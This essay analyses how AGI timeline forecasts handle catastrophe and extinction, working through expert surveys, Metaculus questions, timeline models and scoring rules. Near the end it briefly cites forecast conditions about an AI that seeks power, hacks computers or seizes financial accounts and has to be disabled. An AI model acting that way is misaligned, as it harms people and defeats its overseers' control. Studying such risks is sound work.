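A reader who knows the formula for a never share might try to use the extinction answers as *q*. The 2023 curve for HLMI reaches 50% in 2047 and 80% in 2110. If *q* were 5%, the median answer for extinction or disempowerment, the chance of HLMI would reach 50% when the original curve was at 52.6%. A straight line between the 2047 and 2110 points puts that in 2052 or 2053, but the curve flattens after 2047, so the delay would be somewhat shorter. If AI had only a 1% chance of destroying humanity before HLMI, the delay would be at most about a year.

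The larger adjustment is wrong because most of the 5% probably comes from futures in which HLMI arrives before the catastrophe. Some of it may also come from futures in which people lose power but research continues. The 5% excludes pandemics and wars unrelated to AI, which could also stop research. The date question excluded every major disruption, so adding back only those caused by AI would still not give an all-inclusive forecast.

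The median date and the median risk may also not describe any one person. In Sandberg and Bostrom's poll, people who gave later dates for a 10% chance of human-level AI were more likely to expect its consequences to be neutral, with a correlation of 0.8. Anyone who wants to adjust the dates for risk should therefore do so for each respondent before combining the results.

Multiple-choice questions make the connection even harder to see. In the Cybernews poll of 103 researchers, more than four in ten gave at least a 10% chance to an AI-caused catastrophe this century, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*. Only 3.9% said that AGI cannot be achieved. These answers are compatible even if some researchers expect the catastrophe to come before AGI. Someone who sees a 10% chance of the catastrophe coming first, and otherwise expects AGI in four years, would still choose "three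 to five years".

### A panel that asked for the probability first

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters every month. In April and May 2026, panelists estimated the chance of AGI before 2100 separately from its date, which are the two estimates needed for an all-inclusive forecast. The question does not exclude catastrophe, so a panelist who thinks one might come before AGI should give a lower probability of AGI before 2100.

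The experts put that chance at 80%, which makes their all-inclusive median 2057 or 2058 instead of the published 2050. The median superforecaster also gave 80%, with a conditional median of 2047. If the superforecasters' dates are spread like the experts', their all-inclusive median is about 2054.

These results depend heavily on the 80% chance experts gave AGI before 2100. If they had kept the same conditional dates, the all-inclusive median would be about 2053 with a 90% chance and about 2063 with a 70% chance. The Forecasting Research Institute's headline of 2050 would be the same in both cases.

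The calculation also combines the median answers to two questions, which may come from different people. Suppose that three experts give AGI a 95%, 80% and 50% chance before 2100, and that their conditional medians are 2040, 2050 and 2060 in some order. The group's medians are always 80% and 2050. If each person's probability rises after their median as quickly as the panel's does, the median of their three all-inclusive dates depends on who gave which year:

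| Date from the expert at 95% | Date from the expert at 80% | Date from the expert at 50% | Median of the all-inclusive dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2050 | 2040 | 2060 | about 2052 |
| 2040 | 2050 | 2060 | 2057 or 2058 |
| 2060 | 2040 | 2050 | about 2062 |
| 2040 | 2060 | 2050 | 2067 or 2068 |

Disagreement on the real panel is large enough for this to matter. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that about half of the total variation in forecasts came from differences between experts, and the other half came from each expert's own uncertainty. The Institute could avoid the problem by calculating an all-inclusive date for each panelist and publishing the median of those dates.

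The LEAP date also can't be compared directly with the one from AI Impacts. LEAP's 2050 is eight years later than the 2042 in the latest AI Impacts survey, even though AI Impacts' milestone, HLMI, is more demanding and its answers were collected 16 months earlier. The conference authors AI Impacts surveyed may expect faster progress than LEAP's mix of experts. But the two groups also answered under different conditions, and LEAP's requirement that panelists agree adds a delay unrelated to the technology.

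### What makes up the other 20%

LEAP didn't ask panelists how much of the remaining 20% they attributed to catastrophe. The same survey asked what would enable or block AGI by 2040. The answers might show whether panelists had catastrophe in mind, but the Institute's summary doesn't report them.

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports a survey of the panel taken a few weeks later. Experts estimated, for each of two scenarios, the chance that AI causes a catastrophe in which more than 10% of humanity dies within five years. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks.

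| Progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

AI in the rapid scenario would already have the abilities that LEAP's definition of AGI requires, so nearly all of that 10% would come after success. The slow scenario is more relevant to the 20%. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the experts' median for extinction from AI by 2100 was a quarter of their median for a catastrophe on this scale. Applying that ratio to the 2% gives about a 0.5% chance of extinction. Some of that would also come after AGI, which could still arrive later in the century even if progress is slow until 2030. AI destroying humanity before AGI arrives therefore probably accounts for less than one of the 20 percentage points, though this estimate combines medians from two groups of experts who answered almost four years apart.

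Other catastrophes could account for more. In the slow scenario, the median expert attributed roughly 30% of all risk on this scale to AI, which implies about a 7% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100. Most of these catastrophes would leave survivors, but some could delay AGI past 2100, and LEAP's question does not distinguish such a delay from a permanent end to research.

Smaller disasters could also lead governments to stop AGI. Experts gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. They also gave a 50% chance that by 2030 the US, the UK or the EU will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. Some panelists expected warning events to lead to protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. Someone who expects those rules to become a lasting ban could think AGI is unlikely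 because AI is dangerous, but still see almost no chance that AI destroys humanity first.

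## How do forecasting platforms and timeline models treat catastrophe?

AI Impacts and earlier survey teams told many of their respondents to assume that no disaster would interrupt research. The prediction site Metaculus makes no such assumption in its best-known questions about AGI, so its users must decide for themselves how to treat catastrophe. Timeline modelers have often left catastrophe out, and some have not made this clear. Sanders and Allyn-Feuer are an exception, because they gave each kind of disaster its own probability and multiplied it in.

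### What the Metaculus rules require

Metaculus has two long-running questions about the date of AGI, each with more than 1,700 forecasters. In the newest 2026 figures, the median forecast is September 2027 for a "weakly general" AI system and November 2030 for the first general one. Forecasters give the general system a 25% chance of arriving by March 2028 and a 75% chance by October 2036.

To count as general, a system must pass a two-hour Turing test with judges trying to identify it as a machine, assemble a complicated model car, and score highly on tests of knowledge and programming. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on another prediction site, gives the full rules. A system qualifies if someone demonstrates all these abilities, its developers credibly state that it has them, or a committee of the question's author and two AI experts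 decides that it does. The official date is the day the public could first learn of the system's abilities. The rules contain nothing about human extinction, and neither does an early version of the rules for the weakly general system, in Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*.

The Metaculus rules don't tell forecasters to leave any futures out, so the date, read literally, takes all of them into account. A future in which everyone dies in 2035, before anyone has announced a qualifying system, counts as one in which AGI hasn't arrived by the end of the question's range. The date therefore avoids the sudden jump that a commenter on *Don't Condition on no Catastrophes* described.

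Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) lets users put some of their probability after the end of its date range. In August 2025, they gave a 1.4% chance to dates after 2199. This should include the chance that AGI never arrives as well as the chance that it arrives after 2199, so at face value users gave at most a 1.4% chance to AGI never arriving. Their median at the time was July 2032, and leaving out the 1.4% would have moved it earlier by less than two months.

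Such a small number may be unreliable, because users enter their forecasts by moving sliders, which probably capture their views about the middle of the curve better than their views about its far end. The weakly general system is also an easier milestone, so it should be less likely never to arrive. Yet Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) had a larger share beyond the range, 2.3%, although its median was five years earlier.

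A forecaster who sees no chance of a catastrophe could still give "never" a 2.3% chance because the question's tests are out of date. The early version required the weakly general system to do well on SAT mathematics with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data, and to explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play. Developers might build far more capable systems without ever meeting these conditions.

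Metaculus users do consider disruption. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* preserves a March 2026 list of factors that users thought could affect when the first general AI system arrives. A Chinese war with Taiwan had the most votes, 84, and strong US regulation of AI companies had 52. Extinction was not among the eight factors shown.

Someone who followed AI Impacts' instructions would have ignored the possibility of a war over Taiwan when estimating a date for HLMI. That should make the survey's date earlier than Metaculus's, but the survey's date is 2042, about 11 years later. Differences in the milestones, the forecasters and when they answered must matter much more than the assumption about disruption.

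### What the related questions imply about the order of events

Metaculus users have also answered many questions about extinction and war. The table shows the newest figures found for five of these questions, the first from 2026 and the others from late 2025.

| What users forecast | Answer | Does extinction or war come before AGI? |
|---|---|---|
| Humans are extinct five years after AGI | 1% | No, the question assumes AGI |
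| Humans go extinct before 2100 | 1% | Either order |
| AI reduces the population below 5,000 before 2100 | 2% | Either order |
| The last human dies, if AI causes extinction before 2300 | July 2046 (median) | Either order |
| The world reaches 2050 with neither AGI nor a major global conflict | 5% | Neither has happened |

About 1,700 people had answered *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (jzima, 2017), and their forecast was 1%. This covers extinction from any cause, so it is an upper limit on the chance that humanity goes extinct by 2100 without having reached AGI.

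One could try to lower that limit by subtracting the chance of extinction after AGI. *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (will_aldred, 2024), in the top row, seems to provide the number to subtract. If AGI is almost certain to arrive by 2095, a 1% chance of extinction within five years of AGI accounts for nearly all of the 1% chance of extinction before 2100, which would leave almost nothing for extinction before AGI.

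The same subtraction gives an impossible result with slightly older answers. In October 2025, the forecast chance of extinction within five years of AGI was 2%. Two months earlier, Metaculus users gave AGI a 75% chance of arriving by the end of 2041. If early AGI is at least as dangerous as late AGI, these answers imply at least a 1.5% chance that humanity reaches AGI and goes extinct before 2047. But the forecast chance of extinction from any cause before 2100 was 1%, so the chance of extinction before AGI would have to be negative.

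The numbers don't fit together, probably because different people answered each question. Only 142 people gave the 2%. Another 76 gave AI a 2% chance of reducing the population below 5,000, twice the chance that the much larger group gave to extinction from all causes. Those two answers could be consistent if the 76 were counting outcomes with a few thousand survivors, but it is more likely that they were more worried about AI.

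An older set of answers was even less consistent. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compared a direct estimate of a 0.3% chance of extinction before 2100 with a series of questions that together implied a 12.16% chance of losing more than 95% of the population. Both figures could be right, since such a loss would leave up to 400 million people alive. But Metaculus users later estimated a 22% chance that a fall below 400 million would lead to extinction within 20 years. Applying this to the 12.16% gives a 2.7% chance of extinction, nine times the direct estimate.

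In late 2025, the median date for the last human death was July 2046 on Metaculus' *If humanity goes extinct due to an AI catastrophe before 2300* (2022). That date describes only futures in which AI causes extinction, while the AGI median, which was July 2032 that August, describes all futures. The gap of about 14 years therefore doesn't show that users expected AI to kill everyone that long after AGI.

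If AI causes extinction in about 1% of futures, AGI could arrive at almost any time in those futures, or never, without visibly changing the overall AGI curve. Users had put 1.4% of their probability beyond 2199, so the curve is compatible with all of those extinctions coming before AGI, or with AGI always coming first. Their forecast of the extinction date is too wide to help determine the order, since they gave a 25% chance that the last death would come by July 2033 and a 25% chance that it would come after 2084.

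Metaculus' *Will we reach 2050 without the development of artificial general intelligence* (2024) also covers a danger other than AI, major global conflict. Ninety-nine people gave a 5% chance that neither AGI nor such a conflict would happen by 2050. The other 95% covers AGI alone, conflict alone and both. One forecaster might give AGI a 90% chance and conflict without AGI a 5% chance, while another might give them 60% and 35%. Both would answer 5%, though the second gives conflict without AGI seven times the probability. Even the second forecaster might not think that conflict would prevent AGI, which could simply be harder to build than others expect.

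Metaculus could ask directly whether humanity will go extinct before AGI, as it already asks whether people will upload a human mind to a computer before AGI. Users give uploading first a 0.5% chance. Forecasts about extinction would be harder to score.

### Forecasts that assume full speed

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, decided instead to make all its forecasts from then on conditional on progress as fast as is technically feasible. It admitted that it had not been clear about whether its earlier forecasts described that scenario or the real world. Its supplementary documents had implied an adjustment for non-technical slowdowns, such as government intervention, but the authors hadn't thought much about this, and some had explicitly assumed there would be no such slowdowns.

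Their earlier dates are therefore hard to compare with one another. One author's median may be later than another's because they disagreed about the technology or because only one of them allowed for regulation.

A simple version of the group's model shows how much the new assumption leaves out. It forecasts the arrival of an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than give up using AI for coding. Kokotajlo's median estimates are that AI already makes software engineers twice as fast, and that an automated coder would correspond to a speed-up of 20 times. The model tracks the speed-up minus one, which therefore has to grow from 1 to 19. He thinks it doubles every five months. The number of doublings is

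log₂(19) ≈ 4.25

At five months each, they take about 21 months, which puts the automated coder in the spring of 2028. The calculation does not account for a war that destroys the main chip factories in 2027, a worldwide ban on training large models, or an AI that kills everyone, any of which would make that date wrong.

The full model includes many more factors, such as the growth of computing power and how much AI speeds up its own development. With the estimates of Brendan Halstead, another of its authors, it gives the automated coder a 70% chance of arriving by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. His reasons included imprecise data, a possible shortage of reliable and well-aligned AI, and unforeseen problems. He didn't list war, regulation or extinction, so the remaining 20% isn't an estimate of the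 chance of a catastrophe.

The group prefers the new assumption because it thinks forecasting what is technically feasible is more informative than trying to estimate how likely different slowdowns are. This makes sense for a government deciding whether to intervene, which needs to know what would happen if it did nothing. A forecast that already assumed an intervention might make the intervention look unnecessary. The group also wants its model to predict the effects of policies that limit computing power, which requires a forecast without those policies for comparison.

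The authors call their forecasts conditional, but they seem to mean something closer to a catastrophe-removed forecast that also removes setbacks and regulation. They don't mention extinction, though their assumption presumably rules it out too, because extinction isn't a technical limit on the speed of research.

Anyone who wants a date for the real world has to put the slowdowns back. Suppose a reader accepts Halstead's adjusted figures but sees a 30% chance that a war or regulation delays the automated coder by five years. In those delayed futures, its chance of arriving by January 2035 is the 60% that he gives for January 2030. The overall chance is

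0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 60% = 74%

If the same events ended research permanently, the chance would be 0.7 × 80%, or 56%.

Other forecasters have made narrower assumptions. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, wrote at the end of 2011 that he expected human-level AGI around 2028, assuming that nothing extreme such as a nuclear war happened. He left unclear whether a long depression or a disaster caused by AI would also count as extreme.

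Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model forecasts when the computing power needed for transformative AI will be attainable, and gives this about an 8% chance by 2030. Developers might have enough computing power and still never build the AI, because of a ban, a war or a missing idea. Treating Cotra's date as a forecast of when transformative AI will arrive therefore assumes that none of these will stop it.

### Multiplying in the chance of derailment

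Sanders and Allyn-Feuer (2023) explicitly included disasters in their forecast, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*. Their milestone is AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. They listed ten conditions for reaching it by 2043 and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones held. Five concern technology and production, and the other five require the world to avoid "derailment", their term for being thrown off course.

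| Condition | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Developers find the necessary algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AI can learn new tasks fast enough | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs fall to human levels | 16% | 3.8% |
| Robots become good and cheap enough | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows enough | 46% | 1.06% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | 0.67% |
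| War doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.47% |
| A pandemic doesn't derail progress | 90% | 0.42% |
| A severe depression doesn't derail progress | 95% | 0.40% |

The last five probabilities multiply to about 38%, so Sanders and Allyn-Feuer saw a 62% chance that something would derail progress in a world otherwise on track. The five technical conditions alone would give 1.06% instead of 0.40%, so without derailment the estimate would narrowly miss the "<1%" in their title.

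Derailment matters much more to someone who is optimistic about the technology. If the technical conditions had a combined probability of 60%, multiplying by the 38% chance of avoiding derailment would reduce the chance of success by 2043 to 23%. Most of this reduction comes from regulation and war, which together have a 51% chance of derailing progress.

A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that the chance of derailment should be far below 62%. If the technical conditions have only a 1% chance of holding by 2043, then in the few futures where they do hold, they probably start to hold just before the deadline. A war or pandemic would then have very little time to derail anything.

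One author replied that the derailments come before the milestone. The first five probabilities assume nothing derails progress, and the other five describe whether something does derail it in a world that would otherwise succeed. A pandemic in 2025 could therefore count as a derailment, even though most of the technology did not yet exist.

Under the author's interpretation, a later success date makes derailment more likely, which answers the objection that lateness makes it unlikely. If success would come only just before 2043, derailment could happen at almost any point in the 20 years. A constant risk that adds up to 62% over 20 years would add up to only 39% over ten.

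But the critic also noticed that the paper sometimes assumes AGI already exists when it estimates the risk of derailment, for example from a pandemic someone creates with AGI's help. That danger could not have derailed progress in 2025. The author answered that AGI would probably exist for quite some time before it became cheap and capable enough to meet the paper's milestone. This makes the estimate defensible, but the risk would then be concentrated in the later years, after AGI exists.

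The probabilities also have to be consistent with one another. Much of the war risk in the paper involves Taiwan, which makes many of the world's advanced chips. A critic argued that if chip production had expanded massively, Taiwan would probably matter less, so a war there would be less likely to derail AI. The author called this a great criticism and accepted that the estimate might rely too heavily on where chips are made today. The critic also argued that strict regulation would probably slow down algorithms and hardware too, so a world that has met all the technical conditions is less likely to have it.

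The critic would usually leave regulation out, because people who warn about AI often want to describe what will happen if nobody acts. The AI Futures Project assumes full speed for a similar reason. Without the regulation condition, the chance of avoiding derailment rises from 38% to 54%, and the final answer rises from 0.40% to 0.57%.

A larger problem is that Sanders and Allyn-Feuer allowed only for surprises that slow AI down. The critic suggested three that could speed it up: an international race to build AGI, an expensive AGI that makes scientific breakthroughs, and an economic boom that increases investment. Suppose each has a 5% chance of bringing success by 2043 in a world where progress would otherwise be too slow. The chance that at least one does so is 14%, which raises the overall chance of success by 2043 from 0.4% to about 14%. Even if each has only a 1% chance, the overall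 chance is about 3%.

The author agreed that they hadn't explicitly assigned such events a probability and that including them was very reasonable. The critic's percentages are only illustrations, and a world otherwise decades too late would need an enormous acceleration to meet the deadline. But when the starting figure is 1%, even unlikely accelerations matter more than all five derailments combined.

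The 62% also includes delays, because a derailment only has to push the milestone past 2043. A two-year depression, for example, could make a world that would have succeeded in 2042 miss the deadline. The 62% is therefore not the chance that the milestone never arrives. Even the condition about AI itself concerns a delay, so its 10% chance of failing is not a 10% chance that AI destroys humanity first. Someone could accept all of Sanders and Allyn-Feuer's probabilities and still be certain that AI will reach their milestone by 2060. If she mistook the 62% for the chance that it never arrives, she would wrongly conclude that her forecast had no median.

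## Can a forecast that includes human extinction be checked or rewarded?

Forecasting sites check most predictions by waiting for the outcome and scoring each forecaster against it. To encourage honesty, a site needs a proper scoring rule, under which a forecaster expects her best score when she reports the probabilities she believes. The best-known example is the Brier score, a penalty equal to the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes there is a 70% chance of rain and reports 70% expects an average penalty of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.21. Reporting 50% would raise it to 0.25, and reporting 100% would raise it to 0.30.

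A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) proves that the rule on Good Judgment Open and several related platforms is not proper, even for ordinary questions. Extinction is a problem for proper rules too, because they reward honesty only if forecasters can collect their reward whatever the outcome.

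### When nobody survives to pay

Suppose a forecasting site pays people to predict what will have happened by the end of 2040. A forecaster gives a 50% chance that AGI is built and humanity is alive, 10% that AI destroys humanity before AGI is built, and 40% that neither happens. In 2041 the site will add up her squared errors on the three outcomes and pay her more the lower the total is. If AI has destroyed humanity, she gets nothing, whatever she predicted, so putting 10% on extinction can only lower her pay.

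| Outcome by the end of 2040 | Honest report | Report that maximises her reward |
|---|---|---|
| AGI, with humanity alive | 50% | 55.6% |
| AI destroys humanity first | 10% | 0% |
| Neither | 40% | 44.4% |
| Average penalty, with no penalty if humanity is extinct | 0.458 | 0.444 |

Her best strategy is to divide the probabilities of the two outcomes with survivors by 90%, the chance that humanity survives. She would then report 50/90, or about 56%, for AGI and zero for extinction. The site would publish this as a forecast covering all outcomes, even though it is conditional on survival.

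A different formula wouldn't help. If *e* is her probability of extinction, then whatever rule the site uses,

expected reward = (1 − *e*) × (average reward if humanity survives)

A higher *e*, the forecaster's probability of extinction, shrinks the expected reward of every report by the same proportion, so it doesn't change which report is best. Two forecasters who agree about what will happen if humanity survives should therefore submit the same report, even if one thinks extinction has a 1% chance and the other 90%.

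The date of payment also matters, because AGI could arrive and then kill everyone before the site pays. Suppose the forecaster still gives AGI a 50% chance by 2040, but 20 of those 50 percentage points are futures in which AGI kills everyone before payment. She can collect in only 70% of futures, and AGI has arrived in 30 of those 70 points, so her best report for AGI falls to 43%. If the site paid as soon as AGI arrived, her best report would be 56% again, provided she had time to use the money.

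Suppose a forecaster can be rewarded only if humanity survives, and she gives destruction before success a 1% chance. The chance of AGI she should report by a given date then rises only slightly, from 50% to 50.5%. The effect is much worse on a question about extinction itself, because her best answer is zero.

Some Astral Codex Ten readers raised the same worry about the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, complaining that nobody can receive money, praise or a trophy for predicting the end of the world. The blog's *The Extinction Tournament* doubts that this explains the tournament's low estimates. Most of the prize money rewarded other things, such as persuasive arguments and correct forecasts of smaller disasters, and the organisers were mainly asking people with good records for their honest views. The probabilities were also too low for anyone to gain much by misreporting them.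 If humanity survives, someone who gave extinction a 3% chance has a Brier penalty of 0.0009, compared with zero for someone who gave it no chance. This difference gives forecasters little reason to lie, but it also gives them almost no reason to work out whether the right answer is 3% or 0.3%.

### Predicting what other forecasters will say

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing forecasters with strong records into separate teams and rewarding each person for predicting the other team's median answer. The organisers can then pay everyone within days, without waiting for the outcome, even if the question is about 2100.

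Rewarding forecasters for agreeing with each other may not reward accuracy. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie estimating how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, with a prize for each if all three give the same number. They could all write zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Once they agree, nobody gains by changing their answer, so the prize alone doesn't favour the careful estimate. But if everyone knows that at least one of them will always do the serious modelling, and expects anyone who does it to reach the same answer, the others can win only by doing it too.

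Their more general model assumes that a forecaster cares both about the truth and about the prize. If *α* is the weight she gives to the truth and *π* the weight of the prize, her best report is a weighted average:

report = (*α* × her own estimate + *π* × the average she expects from others) / (*α* + *π*)

When a forecaster expects the others to be unbiased, her own estimate matches the one she expects from them, so she reports what she believes. If she gives extinction a 10% chance but expects the others to say 1%, and the two numbers get equal weight, she would report 5.5%. Karger and colleagues think forecasters with good records should have little reason to suspect each other of bias. That may be true for elections and oil prices, but people who disagree about extinction from AI often think the other side is badly wrong.

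Private information causes a similar problem, since a forecaster gains nothing from a fact the other team doesn't know. Large teams reduce this problem because they are more likely to find the fact. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding it, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. Friends on opposite teams could also agree on their answers in advance, but organisers can make this harder by keeping the teams anonymous.

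Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 on 1,284 people recruited online, who forecast ten things about the end of that month, including COVID-19 cases, the weather and the stock market. The researchers randomly split them into three groups. The first was told that the most accurate forecasters would win $100, the second that the prizes would go to those whose forecasts were closest to those of a panel of superforecasters, and the third that a lottery would decide. On the main measure, where lower is better, the median scores were −0.53 for people judged on the outcome, −0.52 for those judged against the panel and −0.34 for the lottery group. On a second measure, which used each person's full range of estimates, judging people on the outcome worked slightly better.

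So predicting a good panel's forecasts can motivate people about as well as predicting actual outcomes, at least over four weeks and on subjects with plenty of public data. The panel was useful in that test because superforecasters are good at such questions, but nobody has shown that they are good at forecasting extinction.

For questions about years after 2030, tournament participants gave their own forecast and also predicted what the superforecasters and experts would say. According to Hadshar, the reciprocal score depended on the predictions about others. Someone could therefore put extinction at 25%, correctly predict that superforecasters would say less than 1%, and still score well. This removes the pressure to conform, but it doesn't directly reward the person's own forecast.

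The people who best predicted others' answers gave lower risks themselves. The fifth of experts with the highest reciprocal scores gave a median 0.24% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, compared with 3% for all the AI experts. For superforecasters, the corresponding figures were 0.088% and 0.38%. If people who are good at predicting others' answers are also good at predicting the future, this is a reason to favour the lower figures. But the top fifth of experts was only five people. Superforecasters also scored higher than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small group who often discuss forecasts with each other. Hadshar acknowledges that this familiarity might explain their advantage.

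Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group had materially changed the other's views after four months of discussion, even with incentives to share their best arguments.

### Asking a panel what happened

People may also disagree about whether a milestone has arrived. LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, deals with this by asking forecasters to predict the panel's later judgment. In 2025 it described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to 2030, and asked what percentage of panelists would choose each one at the end of 2030 as the best match for what had happened. The average expert's answer for "rapid" was 23%. The Institute's report presented this as a 23% chance that the rapid scenario would be the best match.

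Those are different quantities, as titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, pointed out after another forum user, Yarrow Bouchard, had noticed the problem. Take an expert who really does give rapid progress a 23% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20% to choose it even if it doesn't. The average share she expects is

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%

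This is her best answer because the Institute scores squared errors. If it scored errors without squaring them, her best answer would be 20%, because she thinks that share is more likely. By the same calculation, an expert who shared her opinion of the panel but answered 23% would be giving rapid progress only about a 4% chance.

Few people probably did this arithmetic in the middle of a long survey. The question was three and a half pages long, mostly describing the scenarios, and one superforecaster on the panel later admitted misreading it. The answers may therefore mix expected shares with probabilities, and nobody can now separate the two.

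The Institute corrected its report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. Ezra Karger, its research director, defended asking about the panel. He argued that a stubborn panelist might call progress rapid whatever happened, but that it is still useful to learn what that person expects colleagues to say, particularly since researchers can score the answer. He also thought the mistake had little effect on the report's main findings. titotal accepted that the mistake concerned only one question out of 18, but thought it was among the most important. The suggested solution was to ask experts directly for the probability of rapid progress, and then ask a separate question about the panel that researchers can score. This seems right, because a single number can't show both what someone believes about AI and how far they trust the panel.

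LEAP's 2026 question about AGI avoids this confusion because it asks for a probability rather than a share of the panel. But no panel would be left to report that AI had destroyed humanity, so using a panel settles what counts as AGI without making extinction easier to score.

### Paying before the end

Two people who disagree about extinction can bet on it if the person who thinks it likely gets the money first and can spend it before the world ends. In January 2017, the economist Bryan Caplan paid $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by the start of 2030.

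The terms look as if Yudkowsky must think the world has at least a 50% chance of ending by 2030, but this ignores interest. The bet is a 13-year loan that he has to repay only if humanity survives. If he could otherwise borrow at a rate of *r* a year above inflation, he gains on average when his probability of doom is higher than

1 − (1 + *r*)¹³ / 2

This is 50% at an interest rate of zero, 35% at 2%, and about 17% at 4%. At 5.5%, the bet costs him no more than an ordinary loan, so he could accept it without expecting any catastrophe.

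Caplan also has to trust that someone who expects the world to end will still have the money in 2030. And the method is poor at measuring small risks. On a $100 loan, a lender who sees a 1% chance of extinction needs about $1 extra to break even, and one who sees a 0.1% chance needs 10 cents. Any doubt about repayment would hide the difference. The bet's outcome is also the same whether AI ends the world before or after becoming generally intelligent, so it can't show which order is more likely.

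Halperin, Chow and Mazlish (2023), in *AGI and the EMH*, look for the same kind of evidence in the market for loans, where far more money is at stake. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone has little reason to save and good reason to borrow. But so does someone who expects AI to make everyone rich, because money will be worth less to her when she has plenty of it. Either belief, if it became common, should push up real interest rates, which are rates after inflation. A standard economic model gives

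real interest rate = impatience + yearly risk of extinction + *γ* × growth in consumption

Here *γ* measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. If impatience is 1%, *γ* is 1, growth is 2% and nobody expects extinction, the interest rate is 3%. If people come to expect AI to raise growth to 5%, the rate rises to 6%. It also rises to 6% if they instead expect no extra growth but a 3% risk of extinction each year. An economist could not tell from the interest rate alone which they expected.

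In early 2023, Halperin, Chow and Mazlish concluded from low long-term real interest rates that markets were not expecting either kind of AI within about 30 years, though they acknowledged that the markets could be wrong. Their argument avoids the problem of payment, because people who fear extinction can borrow and spend today. But government borrowing and central banks also move interest rates, often by more than a forecaster's fears would. A 1% chance of AI destroying humanity before AI research succeeds, spread over 30 years, would raise rates by only about 0.03 percentage points.

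### Events that happen sooner

Forecasters can also look for earlier events that would change their estimate of the risk. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) notes that researchers can score short-run questions rigorously, but that these may have little to do with extinction, while the most relevant questions may take decades to answer. The tournament had this problem. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that 38 of the tournament's 172 questions now have known outcomes. But the superforecasters and experts gave much the same answers to three questions about how AI would perform on benchmarks by 2030, according to Astral Codex Ten, so the results can't show which group is right about extinction.

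McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, tried to find better questions. They interviewed three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk, and asked each to name events that would greatly change their estimate of the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100. From the interviews they wrote 75 questions with precise conditions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was, and how likely they would consider extinction if the event did or didn't happen.

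The researchers ranked the questions by how much each forecaster could expect to learn from the answer. Suppose a forecaster estimates the risk at 1%, and an event with a 10% chance would raise her estimate to 5.5% if it happened and lower it to 0.5% if it didn't. Her estimate would move by 0.9 percentage points on average. Another event might raise it to 50%, but if that event has only a 1 in 1,000 chance, the average movement is about 0.1 points, so the question is less useful.

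McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 new questions with the ten AI questions that had the most forecasters on two existing platforms. Nine of the 13 were more informative than any of the ten. Among questions with answers by 2030, the new ones were nine times as informative on average. Among questions about 2050 to 2070, they were eleven times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant. The table shows the highest scores, as a percentage of the maximum possible value of information.

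| Question | Source | Score |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual | Interviews | 6.34% |
| AI systems deprive many people of basic rights or resources | Interviews | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning | Interviews | 1.68% |
| Developers have to disable an AI that seeks power | Interviews | 1.59% |
| Pathogens able to cause extinction become feasible | Interviews | 1.37% |
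| Success of a project to align superhuman AI | Existing platform | 0.28% |

The conditions are concrete enough to check. Those in the second row are met if, for example, AI systems in a country freeze assets belonging to at least 1% of its people for more than a year. For the fourth row, developers must try to disable or destroy an AI, at a cost of more than $5 million, after it does something like hack computers or take control of financial accounts.

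Even the best question scored about 6% of the maximum, so its answer would leave most of the uncertainty in place. The ratings came from eight people, who often made their conditional forecasts very quickly. The ratings also depend on how much people think they would change their minds. Someone might say today that a mass killing by AI would raise her estimate tenfold, but then find reasons to treat it as an isolated accident if it happened. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking in 2030, as the answers become known, whether forecasters change their minds as much as they predicted.

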